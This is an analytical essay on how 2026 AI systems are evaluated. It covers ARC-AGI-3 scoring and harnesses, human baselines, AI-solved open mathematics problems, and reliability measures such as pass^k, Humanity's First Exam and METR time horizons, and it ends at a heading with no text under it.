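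Chollet published the first set of ARC puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with the colour of its border. Each puzzle has its own rule, and the official test puzzles are private, but the rules have many concepts in common. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes a small network that solved 44% of the public evaluation puzzles, and points out that every concept needed for those puzzles also appears in the training puzzles.

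Developers can exploit such similarity without seeing the private puzzles, as ARC Prize's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains. A developer asks a model to invent similar puzzles and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, very little in the private test is new to the model. ARC Prize believes something like this has happened, by accident or design. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of plain numbers, the model wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. That is ARC's colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC. The model had almost certainly seen ARC material in training, though this doesn't establish that Google trained it on invented puzzles.

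### How ARC-AGI-3 works

In March 2026 ARC Prize replaced the puzzles with games. ARC-AGI-3 has 135 of them: 25 public, 55 semi-private for testing models that run on their developers' servers, and 55 fully private for a competition. The public games are easier, and ARC Prize deliberately made the private ones work in mostly different ways.

In each game, the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and nothing changes until the player acts. The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but not what counts as winning. In one public game, players must discover that gravity can pull upwards and that clicking on a green support removes it. Later levels add new mechanisms or combine old ones.

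ARC Prize wants the games to test four abilities:

- exploration, which means acting in order to get information
- modelling, which means turning observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next
- goal-setting, which means working out what to aim for without being told
- planning and execution, which means finding a route to the goal and correcting course on the way

All four contribute to a single score, so a low score does not show which one is weak. An evaluator has to study replays of the games to find out.

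To keep the games new, the designers used only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and that some things pursue goals. They avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They also compared games in pairs and considered two games too alike if each needed a 400-line solution program but one program of 400 lines or fewer could solve both.

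Even so, the public games were partly familiar to AI systems. Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded 64 people thinking aloud as they played these games, and compared them with published records of AI agents. One agent likened a game to peg solitaire, and another likened a different game to Lights Out, in which pressing a light also switches its neighbours. Agents correctly identified between 7% and 11% of the mechanisms before encountering them, compared with 4% for people. People don't voice every thought, so their true figure may be higher, but the comparison does not support the idea that the games are less familiar to AI systems than to people.

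### How the score works

For each level that an agent completes, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline for that level. An unfinished level scores zero. If the baseline is 20 actions, an agent that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio penalises agents that try everything until something works. *VISTA* (2026) gives the formula in this form, following the official scoring software. The technical paper prints the square outside the cap, which would allow a level score of 132%, but its text puts the maximum at 115%.

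Later levels count for more. For a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the score is

E = min( (1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ)/(1 + … + n) )

The first part stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by finishing others very quickly. The second part is an average that weights each level by its number. The total score is the average over all games.

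In a game with six levels, the minimum in ARC-AGI-3, an agent that finishes every level but needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%. An agent that matches the baseline on the first five levels but never solves the sixth scores 15/21, or 71%. A system that wins every game can therefore still score 25%.

ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* interprets a score of 100% as a sign that the AI was at least as efficient as the baseline on every level. That is slightly too strong, because a quick level can offset a slow one. An agent that scores the maximum 115% on each of the first five levels could take about 26% more actions than the baseline on the sixth and still score 100% for the game.

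To limit costs, ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. A level finished at that point would earn only 4%, so ARC Prize considers the effect negligible. But the levels are played in order, so a model stopped on one level never reaches the later ones. A model that needed six times the baseline on level 2 and matched the baseline on every other level would score 5% for the game, compared with 91% if there were no limit. The rule could therefore heavily penalize a system that learns slowly at first and then plays well.

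The formula counts only actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves without affecting its score. ARC Prize also argues that using fewer actions means less exposure to danger. This holds only if all actions are about equally risky. In these games a player can undo a move or restart a level, so a high score is weak evidence of caution.

### The people behind the baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's separate account of the human study gives 458. Participants came to a test centre in San Francisco for 90 minutes. ARC Prize paid them about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

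This is the basis for its claim that people can solve 100% of the games, which does not mean that a typical person can solve them all. If only one person in ten could solve a particular game, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers would solve it. In the published data for the public games, players finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players solved the game r11l, but only two of twelve solved sp80. People had similar trouble with ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 online workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles, although 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so workers assigned to them.

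ARC Prize first set the baseline for each level at the second-best player's action count. It later switched to the median because one lucky early choice could give a player a count too low for others to beat. The median covers only players who completed the level, and ARC Prize uses the higher of the middle two counts when the number of players is even. Only two of the twelve players completed the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the higher of their two counts. If ARC Prize had ranked all twelve and put the failures last, the median player would not have finished the level.

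A system that scores 100% is well ahead of the typical tester. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. This score may understate what people can do, because $5 is a weak incentive to persist with a frustrating game, and the median unsuccessful attempt lasted about six minutes.

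### The scores of 2026

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. The standard harness is ARC Prize's own minimal interface. The provider adapter uses the memory features that each developer built for its own model. The June score comes from *Continual Harness* (Karten), and the last three rows come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
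|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Zvi Mowshowitz gives a slightly lower standard score for Fable 5.2, 79%, in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

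Some of the early failures were real failures to learn. For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, researchers and AI tools reviewed 160 replays. The models often noticed what a key did without seeing how that helped them win. They also mistook the games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout and wasted moves as a result. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The same mistake hurt it on the next level, and it never recovered. A model can therefore earn points on a level without understanding the game.

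The way the games were presented may have caused part of the difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4% in March, but it cleared every level of five public games after *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt them as text games. The text versions don't reproduce the logic exactly, because some of the puzzles are spatial, so they may also have been easier. ARC Prize's technical paper argues that perception was not the obstacle, since a model with suitable software around it could solve some of the original games.

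By September the failures had mostly gone. Astra wrote itself short notes in a notation it made up for each game, such as "extend 8 to 3" for a change to one of the moving parts. With the provider adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once the best models understood a game, they generally played it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need much more exploration than people even after they learned to win.

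### What the harnesses change

Under the standard harness, a model can carry forward notes it writes in its visible replies, but it loses its private reasoning after every action. When the record of the game exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest part. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record has room for about 40 frames, but people need about 50 actions for one of the longer public levels. The provider adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and uses compaction, which summarises the earlier part of a long conversation instead of deleting it.

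In July, OpenAI argued that without these features GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again on every turn, although OpenAI had trained the model to build on its earlier reasoning and sells it that way. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been. OpenAI concluded that the official score had measured the harness as well as the model.

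ARC Prize argues for a minimal harness because every model then plays under the same conditions, and because a future AGI should not need special help with a new task. It also had evidence that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while studying a few public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

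That is a good reason to exclude harnesses built for these games, but it applies less to the provider adapter. Keeping a model's reasoning gives the model no information about what a click does. According to the company blog Noqta, Chollet makes a similar distinction and would prohibit harnesses custom-made for the benchmark but allow general settings that every customer can use. ARC Prize now reports both scores.

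The comparison with people also favours the adapter. Human players remember their recent thinking, and a person who forgot it after every move would probably play badly. DeepMind's framework also supports testing the whole system, because it applies regardless of mechanism, so memory supplied by software would count as memory. The adapter score is the relevant one for a customer who wants to know whether a product can learn an unfamiliar task. The standard score is more useful for comparing models from different companies, or for predicting how a model will do in software that its developer did not design.

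Astra's results at different reasoning settings suggest that the two harnesses test somewhat different things. With the adapter, the score hardly depended on how much the model reasoned, ranging from 96.7% with reasoning turned off to 99.9%. Under the standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Strangely, the lowest score came from the "low" setting, and turning reasoning off doubled it to 35.2%. This may be because a model without private reasoning works through the problem in its visible replies, which the standard harness keeps.

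These effects make careless comparisons easy. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely quoted jump from 7.8% to 99.9% comes from comparing Sol in one harness with Astra in the other. The Next Web had made the same error in its earlier coverage. In the same harness, the jump is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for six weeks.

Neither score includes the cost of computation. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience than people to learn the games, but by this comparison it cost about 27 times as much per game.

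### Why a perfect score does not establish AGI

ARC Prize did not accept Astra's score as proof that it was AGI. The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. In September it gave its reasons: the games have a narrow format, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has one fixed goal. Real problems often have none of these features.

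Liu and colleagues looked at how successful players described the mechanisms they had found, and their results suggest why this matters. People gave rough descriptions in half of their games, such as that an enemy follows the player's path. AI agents did so in 14% of theirs and often recorded exact numbers instead. One agent wrote down an enemy's patrol route as five coordinates with a cycle of eight moves. Exact models work very well when the enemy never leaves its route, but they may be less useful in a negotiation, for example, where the other side changes its behaviour in response. The agents' harnesses may have encouraged this precision, so the models might approach other problems differently.

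ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires a system to learn as efficiently as people do, so a system that could not learn simple games efficiently would fail it. Learning those games is only one of many possible tests, however, so passing it is not enough to establish AGI. The low scores in March were therefore better evidence against AGI than the high scores in September were for it, though the harness made both sets of scores weaker evidence.

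Someone who thinks AGI has arrived could object that ARC Prize will always find another test. The foundation plans to release one, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will require systems to create new ideas instead of applying known ones. The objection would be fair if ordinary people also found the new test hard, because failing it would not distinguish machines from people. ARC Prize could answer the objection by stating in advance when it would stop. For example, it could agree to call a system AGI if determined designers spent a year looking for tasks that most people learn easily and the system does not, and found none.

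Astra's score also calls for caution because, by September, developers had been able to study the format for more than a year. ARC Prize had released three public games for a preview competition in July 2025, although the private games still had unpublished rules. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that a developer could train a model on large numbers of imitation games. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI did this. If it did, Astra's score would mostly measure how well the model handles new rules in a familiar kind of game.

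### Whether purpose-built systems can pass

ARC Prize's annual competition tests what people can achieve by preparing specifically for the benchmark. Entrants' systems run offline on limited hardware and play games or solve puzzles that are fully private. The ARC-AGI-2 contest uses grid puzzles like the original ones, but harder. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen won it with 91.25% in the results of 4 December. The previous year's best score was 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%, is unclaimed.

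Narrow systems can do surprisingly well on the grid puzzles. A network with about 7 million parameters, far fewer than language models typically have, reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won a 2025 ARC Prize award. A network of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard in 2026. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program that searches for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the example grids, guided by built-in detectors for features such as shapes and symmetry. The program uses no neural network and solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

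None of these systems could be called a general intelligence, yet each solved puzzles whose rules it had not seen. They could do this because their designers already knew that every problem would be a coloured grid with a short, exact rule. Chollet's formula would include this knowledge in the system's priors, but a percentage score does not account for it.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. It uses an open language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, that was not made for these games. In ARC-AGI-3, each agent tests hypotheses with short bursts of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and useful scripts to files for later use. The system does not train on the test games, although one version used a model that Frieder had improved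 through practice beforehand. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices, none of them decisive alone.

So the system combines the model's general abilities with the designer's good method for investigating an unknown game. The method brings a real improvement, as a good laboratory manual does for a person. But Tufa Labs' 72.56% and GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the standard harness don't show that the two systems are about equally general, because they played different private games under different conditions, and Tufa's team built its system for the contest.

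Purpose-built systems can therefore do well on a novelty test without being general, at least when the format is known in advance. A high score is stronger or weaker evidence of generality depending on how the system was prepared. An evaluator could measure the effect of preparation by giving a finished contest system, unchanged, a new kind of problem that people find about equally hard. A large drop in score would mean that much of the original score depended on preparation for the format.

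### Open problems in mathematics

The answer to an open mathematical problem cannot have leaked into the training data, because nobody knew it. AI systems solved several famous open problems in 2026.

In May an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. With four points the maximum is five pairs, from two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, staying below n^(1+ε) for any positive ε once n is large enough. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

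By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is about maps made from polynomials. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or shrinks areas or volumes near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map undoes the first. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. A map refutes the conjecture if it has a constant non-zero determinant but sends two different points to the same place, because nothing could then undo it. Anyone with algebra software can check both properties. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that the example is extremely quick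 to verify and that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

AI proofs that settle previously unsolved problems are some of the best evidence that AI systems can solve new problems. Nobody who tried the problems had solved them, and the evidence doesn't depend on a baseline, a harness or a private test set. Whether a proof is correct also doesn't depend on who produced it.

Success in mathematics did not guarantee success on other new problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, some set of loops uses every link exactly twice. In the network formed by a cube's edges, the outlines of the six faces do this. But the same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI took the contrast as a sign that something was wrong with the test conditions, and its experiment shows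 that it was partly right. Even with its reasoning retained, though, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below OpenAI's own estimate of 48% for the average human tester, so it was still less efficient than ordinary people at learning simple games.

A list of solved problems also leaves out the failures. Suppose one laboratory tries 1,000 open problems and solves ten, while another tries twelve and solves ten. Both can announce ten solutions, but their success rates are 1% and 83%. The solved problems may be the ones best suited to current models. To get a success rate, mathematicians would have to choose a list of problems in advance, give each system a fixed budget, and publish every attempt.

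It can also be unclear how much of the work the AI did. Faisal credits the proof of the Riemann hypothesis to Levent Alpöge working with Claude. That proof is evidence about what a mathematician and a model can do together. We would need to know who chose the approach and who noticed when it was failing to infer what Claude could do alone.

A model can solve an open mathematics problem without inventing a new method. Some problems stay open because nobody has combined two known techniques in the right way, and a model trained on most of the literature is well placed to try. Solving one is a real achievement, but mathematics is well covered in these models' training data, so it is weaker evidence that a system could cope with a field that has no textbooks.

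Mathematics also has unusually good feedback. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that reasoning models do best where they have plenty of background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and mathematics offers both. A model with a reliable proof checker can make 100 attempts, get 99 wrong, and still deliver a correct proof. A hospital that asks for a better way to run its emergency department has no such checker. The effects of a change take months to appear, other things change in the meantime, and staff may disagree about what counts as an improvement. If the model gave the hospital 100 plans and only one was good, the hospital would still have to work out which one.

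## Reliability across repeated tries and small variations

Most users, like the hospital, have no proof checker to separate good answers from bad ones. They need to know how often a system fails at things it can usually do, and they cannot learn this from an average score.

Suppose two AI agents each process 90% of an insurer's claims correctly. Agent A gets all flood damage claims wrong, which make up a tenth of the total, and gets all other claims right. Agent B gets one claim in ten wrong, and the error can fall on any type of claim. The insurer can send flood claims to its staff and let Agent A handle the rest, but it would have to check everything Agent B does.

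Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can also hide a model's failures. *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability* found that such mistakes are widespread. If 3% of the key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%, so developers may dismiss the last few lost points as noise even when some come from the model's own mistakes.

### pass@k and pass^k

Evaluators who run each question several times can report two different numbers. pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

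pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a 97% success rate per try, the chance that at least one of four tries succeeds (pass@4) is 99.9999%, and the chance that all four succeed (pass^4) is 88.5%. Over 20 tries, pass^k falls to 54%. Pass@k suits a mathematician who can check every attempt and keep the one that works, while pass^k suits a pharmacy that uses a system to tell hundreds of customers how to take their medicine, because every answer must be right.

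The formula p^k assumes that errors are independent. In practice they often cluster, so that a system fails repeatedly on a few questions and rarely on the rest. The table compares a model that has a 97% chance of answering each question correctly with one that always gets the same 97% of questions right and the other 3% wrong.

| | Independent errors | Fully clustered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | 97% | 97% |
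| pass@4 | 99.9999% | 97% |
| pass^4 | 88.5% | 97% |
| Majority vote of three tries | 99.7% | 97% |

If two systems have the same average accuracy, the one whose errors cluster on certain questions has a higher pass^4 and is therefore more consistent than one whose errors are independent. But clustered errors are harder to remove. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer eliminates most independent errors but doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong.

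In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested three fairly small models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, on school mathematics problems written as templates with changeable numbers. The failures were systematic and clustered on some versions of the problems. By concentrating on the versions most likely to cause failure, they needed up to 156 times fewer runs to estimate the failure rate. This matters because a model that fails once in 1,000 tries and one that fails once in 100,000 both look perfect on an ordinary benchmark.

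### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026 Google DeepMind released a benchmark of questions that most people find easy. To build it, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (*Humanity's First Exam*, 2026) started from AI blunders that people had shared on social media, expanded these into a pilot set of 500 prompts, and identified 23 narrow abilities that the prompts required. Then they wrote new "seed" prompts, each for a single ability. In one, the model must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign.

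A seed had to cause at least one error when five models tried it four times each. It also had to meet three "virality" criteria: simplicity (the task and the failure are easy to explain), relatability (people can solve the task with common sense or by looking), and shock value (failure seems absurd in such a capable model). In all, 321 seeds qualified.

The finished benchmark has 544 prompts covering 20 abilities, in 136 families of four. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) describes each family as a seed prompt and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. DeepMind keeps 432 of the prompts private. The models answer without web search, code or a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions), so the results depend very little on a harness.

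Under the main measure, family pass^4, a model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers. A model that always gets three of the prompts right and has an 80% chance of getting the fourth right on each try has a 0.8^4, or 41%, chance of passing the family. Family pass@4 only requires the model to solve the family at least once. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between the two measures the Family Reliability Gap.

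The evaluation covered 18 models from late 2026 and earlier. The top five answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try and reached 100% on family pass@4, but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest family pass^4 score, at 92.4%, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 80.5%. Claude Fable 5.2, which outscored Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness, scored 73.7%. The weakest model scored 18.6%, although it solved more than 98% of families at least once. The gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4 ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

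These errors cluster strongly. Astra got 97.8% of single answers right. If its errors were independent, it would have passed about 70% of the families (0.978^16), but it passed 92.4%. If nearly all its errors were in the families it failed, about 29% of its answers in those families were wrong. A customer who tried one of those questions once would probably see a correct answer.

Astra's score of 7.6% represents only about ten of the 136 families and has a standard error of roughly 2.3 percentage points, so its lead over a close rival could easily be luck. The 12-point difference between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to be explained by luck, even though the two models are within about two points of each other on single tries. An average would almost completely hide this difference, which shows up under the strict measure.

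Visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all errors to misjudged positions, directions or paths, and 23% to miscounted objects. Images appear in 316 of the 544 prompts (58%), so prompts with images produced errors at about twice the rate of text prompts, if not more. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text and symbols, perhaps because a model that has misread a picture then reasons from the wrong facts.

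### What choosing surprising failures does to the estimate

The benchmark leaves out easy questions that the five calibration models always answered correctly, and this inflates the error rate. If models never fail on 950 of 1,000 easy questions and fail one time in five on the other 50, their overall error rate is 1%. The filter removes all 950 but keeps nearly all of the other 50, because each has almost a 99% chance of causing at least one error in the calibration models' 20 combined tries. The error rate on the resulting benchmark is about 20%.

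Astra's score therefore doesn't measure its reliability on everyday questions. Astra failed roughly one in thirteen question families, each built around a question that some model had already answered incorrectly and that reviewers considered embarrassing to miss. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, misreports this as one in thirteen easy questions. Astra's failure rate on ordinary easy questions is probably much lower, though the benchmark cannot show how much.

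The bias should be smaller for the newest models, because Kelly and colleagues chose the seeds in May and June using older models. Their panel of two models from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI could also have affected the ranking. If new models share their predecessors' weaknesses, the benchmark contains more questions that are hard for Google's and Anthropic's models than for OpenAI's.

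Shock value also affects which errors the benchmark includes. Miscounting steaming mugs qualifies because it looks ridiculous, but misreading a smudged 3 as an 8 on an invoice may not, because it looks like a mistake anyone could make. The invoice error could cost a firm far more. The benchmark is better evidence that basic abilities have serious gaps than of how often those gaps matter.

Faisal reports that four people tried each seed and averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the final set includes only seeds that at least three of the four got right. The best models score higher on a single attempt. People might still be more consistent, because some of their errors could be occasional slips or disagreements about what a question means, but nobody has measured how often one person would get all 16 answers right.

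### Reliability metrics for agents

An agent takes actions as well as answering questions, so its reliability has more aspects. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, borrow four dimensions from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and define twelve metrics for them:

- consistency, which is whether repeated runs have the same outcome, follow similar steps and use similar resources
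- robustness, which is whether performance survives tool faults, changes in the environment and rewordings of the instructions
- predictability, which is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success
- safety, which is how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the consequences are

The metric for consistent outcomes is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed on a task. An agent that succeeds every time scores 1, and so does one that fails every time. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds 90% of the time scores 0.64. With few runs the estimate is too generous: over five runs per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success would average 0.2 instead of 0.

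Two further metrics compare the agent's steps across runs, one by the mix of actions and the other by their order. Suppose the agent searches, reads and books in one run, then reads, searches and books in another. The runs get full marks for the mix because they contain the same actions. They score only 1/3 for order because turning one sequence into the other takes two edits out of three steps. An auditor might want the same order every time, but Rabanser and colleagues accept that variety can be desirable in creative work.

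The robustness metrics divide the agent's success rate under changed conditions by its ordinary success rate, capped at 1. Rewording is one small variation that users introduce without noticing, such as writing "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) point out in *ReliableEval* that benchmarks usually test a single wording, although models are highly sensitive to phrasing. They recommend sampling many wordings with the same meaning.

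Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability by averaging consistency, robustness and predictability. The predictability score in this average is one minus the mean of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent that gives a wrong answer scores 0.19 if it was 90% confident and 0.64 if it was 60% confident. The researchers report safety separately because an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of its runs would look excellent in an average.

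Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved considerably but overall reliability improved only slightly, and the leading developers' models had similar results. They conclude that consistency and predictability need the most work. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it does not show whether the pattern has continued.

Part of that pattern may come from the consistency formula. If an agent's success rate on every task rises from 5% to 50%, its consistency falls from 0.81 to zero. The agent has become less predictable but much more useful, and its chance of succeeding four times in a row has risen from almost nothing to 6%. Near the top of the scale, a higher success rate tends to raise consistency, and an agent that succeeds on 97% of runs cannot score below 0.88. Rabanser and colleagues describe the metrics as independent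 of raw accuracy, but this one is only partly independent. Evaluators should report pass^k beside it, because an agent that fails consistently scores low on pass^k.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long it takes people and uses this to summarise a model's ability and reliability together. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

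METR's tasks mostly involve software and research. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, people had up to eight hours to attempt each task and received extra pay for speed or success. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the length is two hours. Leaving out those who failed probably makes hard tasks seem shorter than they are. METR gives the same tasks to models and fits an S-shaped curve of success against the logarithm of task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months, starting from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2.

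The 80% horizon is much shorter. According to tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's figures for two OpenAI models of 2025 were as follows.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |

From o3 to GPT-5, the 50% horizon grew by 49% and the 80% horizon by 25%. Two models with uncertain estimates are too few to establish that reliability is falling behind. But describing GPT-5 as capable of "two-hour tasks" clearly overstates what a user could delegate to it without checking. If its curve keeps the same shape, GPT-5 would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about half a minute. The half-minute figure is a long extrapolation, and a few faulty short tasks could change it a lot.

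The same 80% horizon can result from different patterns of failure. On 25-minute tasks, GPT-5 might always succeed on four tasks in five and always fail on the fifth, or it might have an 80% chance on every task. Its pass^4 would be 80% in the first case and 41% in the second. METR's curve combines differences between tasks with variation between tries, so an evaluator has to repeat individual tasks to separate them.

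The tasks are also becoming too easy for newer models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) acknowledged that even its updated set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* had the same problem with a different set, which models must complete without writing out their reasoning. Astra solved so much of it that its 50% horizon could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. This range is not comparable with METR's figures because of the ban on written reasoning. An 80% or 95% horizon should remain measurable for longer than a 50% one, because it depends on shorter tasks, which evaluators already have.

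### Reliability as a second number in a profile

A profile could use the same approach for each faculty. Burnell and colleagues treat random variation in a model's answers as a source of uncertainty about its score. For a user, that variation is also a property of the system, and a profile could report it.

The demand scales described earlier make this fairly simple. The model with an ability of 3.5 and a slope of 2, for example, has a 95% chance of success at demand level 2.0. With a slope of only 0.5, it would not reach 95% even at level 0. If the evaluator reported the 95% level beside the ability, an employer could see where the system is dependable as well as where it begins to struggle. As with METR's horizons, the evaluator would also have to repeat questions and report pass^4, since the curve alone cannot separate a persistent weakness from an occasional slip.

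The second number would need a stated context. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) treats reliability as the probability of failure over a specified period under specified conditions of use. A memory score of 95% on short shopping lists would be weak evidence that a legal assistant can remember the details of a hundred contracts.

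It would also take many more questions than Humanity's First Exam has. The benchmark averages about seven families per ability, and has only two for reasoning about causes and hypothetical situations. To estimate a true family pass rate of 90% with a standard error of 2 percentage points, an evaluator would need 225 families per ability. With ten abilities, four prompts per family and four tries per prompt, each model would have to give 36,000 answers.

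Turning these rates into human percentiles would be harder because people remember questions they have just answered, which means a second try is not independent of the first. An evaluator could instead give each person each of the four variations in a family once, with other questions in between, and test models the same way. A pharmacy would still need the failure rate itself to know how many wrong doses to expect.

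## Keeping abilities under delay, lost tools and pressure

A failure rate holds only for the conditions in which evaluators measured it. A system that rarely gets a dose wrong in an ordinary test may do worse when its drug database is offline or a customer keeps insisting that the answer is wrong. Reynolds, who wants to weight the domains of a profile by their importance, has also proposed a way to measure how well a system keeps its profile under such conditions.

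### Intelligence as a stable cluster

Reynolds argues that general intelligence consists of abilities plus the mechanisms that hold them together. He borrows the idea of a homeostatic property cluster from the philosophy of science, where it means a group of properties that usually occur together because something causes them to. Members of a species, for example, share many features because they have common ancestors and breed with one another, though no single feature is essential.

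A person can compensate in similar ways. A tired student whose working memory is failing may write down each step of a calculation and still get the right answer. Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, describe a stranger case in which tadpoles can learn from what they see even after researchers transplant their eyes to their tails.

A profile made in one sitting shows the abilities but not the mechanisms. Reynolds therefore wants evaluators to repeat the tests in worse conditions, and defines three indices, each from 0 to 1, to summarise the results.

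### Three indices and a total

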